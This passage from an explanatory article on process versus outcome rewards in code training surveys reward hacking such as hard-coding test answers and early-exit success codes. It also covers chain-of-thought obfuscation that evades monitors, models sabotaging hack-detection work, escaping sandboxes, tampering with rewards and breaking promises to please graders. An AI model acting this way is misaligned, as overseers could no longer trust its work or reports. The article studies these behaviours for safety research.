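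Applying the gate to the pass rate would leave only the outcome reward, because every program that passes the full suite already has a pass rate of 1. Applying it to line scores would remove the signal from groups in which every program fails, which is where Dai and colleagues wanted their PRM to help. *MiMo*'s strict rule is a compromise, because a policy would have to special-case a whole group of tests before the shortcut earned any reward.

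## Effects on alignment beyond the code

A model that special-cases tests during training may learn a general way of earning reward and apply it to tasks that have no tests. This concerns researchers in AI alignment, who try to make models pursue what their developers and users intend. Some of them have long argued that rewarding a model's steps is safer than rewarding its results. Line-level rewards seem to reward steps, but most derive their scores from the final tests.

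### The safety case for supervising steps

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), of the research organization Ought, argue in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* for process-based systems, in which people break a task into steps they understand and supervise each step directly. Developers of an outcome-based system instead optimize it end to end on its final results. Stuhlmüller and Byun's long-term worry is that a capable outcome-based system will find ways to score well that its developers neither foresaw nor wanted. They also point to tasks such as long-range forecasting, where nobody can check the result in time to use it as a reward.

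In motivating their experiments on math problems, Uesato and colleagues made the related argument that feedback on steps selects reasoning that people understand, while feedback on outcomes may select obscure strategies if those are the easiest way to get a good result. Lightman and colleagues added that step supervision directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. Their PRM also picked correct answers more often than a reward model trained on final answers, so the safer method did not reduce performance in their experiments.

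The argument depends on reviewers who can recognize a good step. They may approve a plausible mistake or reject a sound but unfamiliar method. The approach is meant to limit a model to methods that people can follow, but this is a drawback when an unfamiliar method works better. Reviewers also can't read every step of every rollout, so a learned model usually has to predict their approval. Cheng and colleagues used a process reward model based on human step labels, and their policy still learned to write preliminary thinking and leave out the solution.

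### Keeping later rewards away from earlier steps

*MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, turns the idea into a training objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the update for a step depends on all the rewards that follow it. This lets a model learn to take a harmless-looking step now because it makes a trick possible later. MONA removes the later rewards and adds an overseer's judgment of the step:

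reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer's approval is an estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can therefore encourage planning, but the model gets credit only for plans the overseer considers useful. Later outcomes do not change the reward for the earlier step.

In a made-up example, an agent writes tests for `count_pos`, then writes the function, and receives a reward of 1 if the function passes those tests. The agent could write thorough tests or a single easy one, such as `[-4, -7]`.

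| Tests written first | Chance of passing them later | Overseer's approval | Ordinary reward | Ordinary reward plus approval | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 40% | 0.6 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| One easy list | 95% | 0.2 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 0.2 |

Ordinary training favours the easy test. Adding approval narrows the gap but does not reverse it, because the agent still benefits from making its second step easier. Training with MONA favours the thorough tests, but the agent can still special-case them in the second step because doing so is rewarded immediately. *MONA* accepts this tradeoff on the grounds that hacks within a single step are easier to deal with than hacks spread over several.

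The drawback is that training relies heavily on the overseer. If each line of a program were a step, `n = 0` would get no credit when the program later passed its tests, so the policy would learn to write it only if the overseer could tell that it was useful.

### Why prefix labels do not express approval

A prefix label estimates how likely a partial program is to pass the final tests once completed. The estimate comes from sampling endings and running those tests, so it scores earlier lines by the final outcome and does not separately judge the method.

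The special-cased `count_pos` illustrates the difference. It returns 2 for `[3, -1, 2]`, 1 for `[0, 5]` and 0 for everything else. With the original four tests, every line gets +1. Thorough hidden tests change only the label on the last line, so the other lines still get +1.

| Lines | Label from the four tests | Label from thorough hidden tests | A reviewer's likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, function header | +1 | +1 | Acceptable |
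| 2 to 5, two hard-coded answers | +1 | +1 | Unacceptable |
| 6, `return 0` | +1 | −1 | Unacceptable |

Lines 2 to 5 keep their +1 because the policy can still finish the function with a correct count. The hard-coded answers are right for those two lists, so the finished program passes any test. Better tests make the label a better estimate of whether the program will work, but they do not make it penalize hard-coding.

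Scores learned from outcomes can still resemble human judgments, as Uesato and colleagues found with math problems. Sound reasoning usually leads to correct answers in school mathematics, so a model that learns to predict correct answers also learns something about sound reasoning. A process reward model for code may likewise learn to give hard-coded answers low scores if programs that contain them usually fail. The resemblance is weakest when a shortcut reliably passes the tests, and the safety argument depends on a judgment independent of the test results in those same cases.

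A fixed rule, such as a linter check, could reject any comparison between a function's whole input and a literal list, regardless of later test results. Of the systems that train on ordinary code, the one by Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues comes closest to this, because it assigns a linter's findings to particular tokens. But a rule covers only the pattern it was written for. The policy could evade this one by replacing `xs == [3, -1, 2]` with a check of the list's length and first element. A human reviewer would catch this, but human review costs much more.

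Even an independent score does not produce MONA's objective if PPO adds the scores of later lines to it. If a reviewer gives line 2 a low score but gives high scores to ten lines that it makes possible, the sum can still favour line 2. The safety argument for process supervision therefore requires both a score that ignores later results and an update that does not credit earlier steps with later rewards. Dai and colleagues' line rewards meet neither requirement, so the argument does not apply to them, though this does not count against them as a way to train better programmers.

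### Rewarding code and rewarding written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they write code. A process reward could apply to either, and a model might edit either to earn more reward. Removing a special case from the code changes what the program does, whereas a model can delete a sentence about cheating from its reasoning and still cheat.

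Suppose a hack and a correct honest solution each earn a reward of 1, a monitor subtracts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions the hack, and an honest attempt succeeds 20% of the time. An honest attempt then earns 0.2 on average, a hack with candid reasoning earns 0.5, and a hack with innocent-looking reasoning earns 1. A penalty meant to discourage cheating therefore leaves the highest reward for cheating that the reasoning conceals.

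In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks in which it could cheat. A second model read its chain of thought and penalized plans to cheat. Under strong pressure from this penalty, the first model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention, and the second model could not detect the cheating.

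Developers have reason to keep a model's chain of thought candid. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding by Thaman that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the chain of thought. Reading such a rationale can reveal the hack without any analysis of the code. Anthropic tries not to train on the chain of thought for this reason, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that a fraction of the company's training runs accidentally did so because of several configuration errors. Anthropic froze its production training environments for about a month in April 2026 and, among other repairs, added safeguards against such accidental training.

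Reasoning can become unreadable even when developers leave it unrewarded. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) examines why chains of thought come to include strange and seemingly nonsensical language. Koller proves that training on verifiable rewards puts no limit on this drift, whereas imitation training does. In experiments, drift appeared when the model had to learn a kind of reasoning that developers could not draw out of the original model. Koller also proves that limiting the drift limits the expected reward. Developers who use a process reward or a drift penalty to keep reasoning readable on the hardest tasks may therefore have to give up some performance.

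Readable reasoning can also mislead monitors. Anthropic examined incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during security exercises that they had been told were simulated. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that its environment was a simulation despite strong evidence that it was real. Anthropic's newer monitors that read the chain of thought missed this incident when run on the record, because the reasoning led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

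These findings bear on code-training methods such as ReCode, which rewards reasoning that a learned model rates highly, but only when the program passes its tests. Its benchmark gains do not show whether the reasoning still reflects how the policy arrived at the program. If the reward model rated respectable explanations above candid ones, a program that special-cases its tests would receive a higher reward with a respectable explanation than with a candid one. StepCodeReasoner is less exposed to this problem because it rewards predictions of what a program will print, which the interpreter can check.

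Some proposals would go further and judge the model's reasoning. An exchange in *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* starts from the claim that rewarding outcomes strengthens whatever reasoning is good at achieving them. One reply suggests rewarding good outcomes only when they follow from principled reasoning, and another suggests a process reward model that scores how well the whole chain of thought follows the model's stated principles. Such a reward model would supply the independent judgment that prefix labels lack, but it would also put direct training pressure on the chain of thought, which monitors rely on. Its value therefore depends on whether training improves the policy's motives or only how the policy describes them.

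### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

A loophole in the tests may affect more than the correctness of a model's programs. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it on coding environments they knew to be vulnerable, taken from Anthropic's production runs. One hack made the test program exit early with a code that signals success.

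As the model learned to hack its reward, it also misbehaved more in tests, in ways the training had never rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Ordinary RLHF afterwards made the model behave well in chat-like conversations, but it remained misaligned in agentic tasks.

The wording of the training prompt strongly affected how misaligned the models became. According to The Decoder, models encouraged to hack showed the least misalignment, and those warned against it showed the most. The study reports that telling the model that hacking was acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*, reduced misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model still hacked nearly all the time. Hacking probably teaches the model to break rules only when it goes against instructions. Anthropic uses inoculation prompting as a backstop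 in training Claude.

Reward hacking has also led to other misbehaviour in models not made by Anthropic. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduced part of this effect outside a company's production training, including in the open model Olmo-7b. Models told about the hacks in the prompt produced the most extreme examples of misalignment, but some models that had learned about the hacks from documents were misaligned more often overall.

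In a second experiment, described in August 2026, Anthropic did not rely on a single family of tricks but trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments that models had hacked in earlier runs or that reviewers had found to be hackable. Researchers then placed the model in simulated security incidents, with another language model producing the results of its actions. The model showed a tendency to break out of its simulated *sandbox*, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and to attack simulated outside systems. In other tests it was willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building bioweapons when a grader would reward it.

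The same model before this training and several released Claude models behaved less badly in the security simulations. The comparison with the earlier version is more useful because it rules out that the behaviour was there from the start. But the researchers chose all 80 environments for their flaws, so the experiment shows what training only on flawed environments can do, and doesn't show how much a few of them among thousands would matter.

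Flawed environments are common enough that the question matters in practice. During its April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. In February it had discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, apparently because some other environments did. It had also learned to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers, much as a math model padded its answers to raise its PRM score.

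Some misconduct cannot be traced to the reward. After the security incidents, Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning that let Claude Mythos 5 treat the real internet as a simulation. It found examples in reinforcement learning runs, but they did not become more frequent during training, and it found no single root cause. Adding environments designed to teach aligned behaviour did reduce biased reasoning on a separate test.

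### Whether models learn to please the grader

A model that hacks one kind of test may have learned only a narrow habit. A more worrying possibility is that it is *reward-seeking*, meaning that it forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. Reward-seeking is hard to measure because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves exactly like a well-aligned one.

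Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing the model's beliefs. They train one copy of a model on invented documents which state that graders reward one behaviour and that another party, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. In one example the two behaviours are list comprehensions and ordinary loops, either of which would do for `count_pos`. The researchers' summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as a difference between the copies:

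grader gap = rate of behaviour f when the grader wants f − rate of f when the other party wants f

In each case the opposing side wants the opposite of f. The gap would be about 0 for a model that ignored both sides, 100 percentage points for one that always followed the grader, and −100 for one that always followed the other party.

They applied this to *checkpoints* of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, versions saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as the run went on, while gaps between other pairs of parties changed comparatively little.

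In the clearest example, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then can't finish the task without it.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested it only in that condition would conclude that training had improved its character.

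Two checks support the method. Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party, and on short Python tasks the gap was largest for that party every time. After other researchers trained an openly available OpenAI model to hack, its gap rose from 33 points to 86. The gap changed far less in a version of Kimi K2.5 trained to hack, which matched its trainers' impression that it had learned hacking less thoroughly.

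At the early checkpoint, training on either set of documents lowered promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably as a side effect of drawing attention to honesty. The difference between the two resulting rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone. The trend comes from a single training run, and its strength varied between evaluations.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the procedure with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards. It did not find the tendency to side with the grader. Olmo 3 differs from o3 in size, training data and amount of reinforcement learning, and any of these could explain the result. The result shows at least that training on verifiable rewards does not always produce measurable reward-seeking. Olmo-7b did become misaligned when researchers taught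 it to hack, so whether rewards can be exploited may matter more than whether they are verifiable.

### What decides which traits spread

Researchers have also begun to study more generally why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common.

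More varied training may make reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards can help in every environment, whereas a trick that fools one test program helps only there. *Physics of RL* explores this hypothesis with a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to dominate by the end, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. This result comes from a simplified model, but it suggests that a trait's initial rarity offers limited protection as developers add environments.

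None of the experiments on wider behaviour isolates the effect of reward density. MacDiarmid and colleagues varied how the prompt described hacking, and Anthropic's later experiment compared a model before and after training on hackable environments. Højmark and colleagues varied the amount of reinforcement learning and the model's beliefs, and the work on Olmo 3 compared versions before and after one stage of training. Wong and colleagues compared a pass/fail reward with one based on the pass rate, but they measured hacking only within the coding environment.

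Calculating the advantages gives some idea of what such an experiment might find. The four failing programs in the pass-rate example had rewards of 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Suppose the reasoning behind the first two included guesses about which lists the tests contained, and the reasoning behind the other two did not. Under the outcome reward, all four advantages are 0, so this group does not reinforce guessing. Under the pass rate, the first two have an average advantage of +0.25 and the other two −0.25, so the update reinforces guessing even though all four programs fail.

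If the two better programs had instead come from careful reasoning about the task, the same update would have strengthened careful reasoning. Partial credit lets training reinforce traits that go with a higher score, even in groups where a pass/fail reward would reinforce none. On hard problems, where full passes are rare, rewarding the pass rate may therefore shape a model's habits long before the model produces a correct program.
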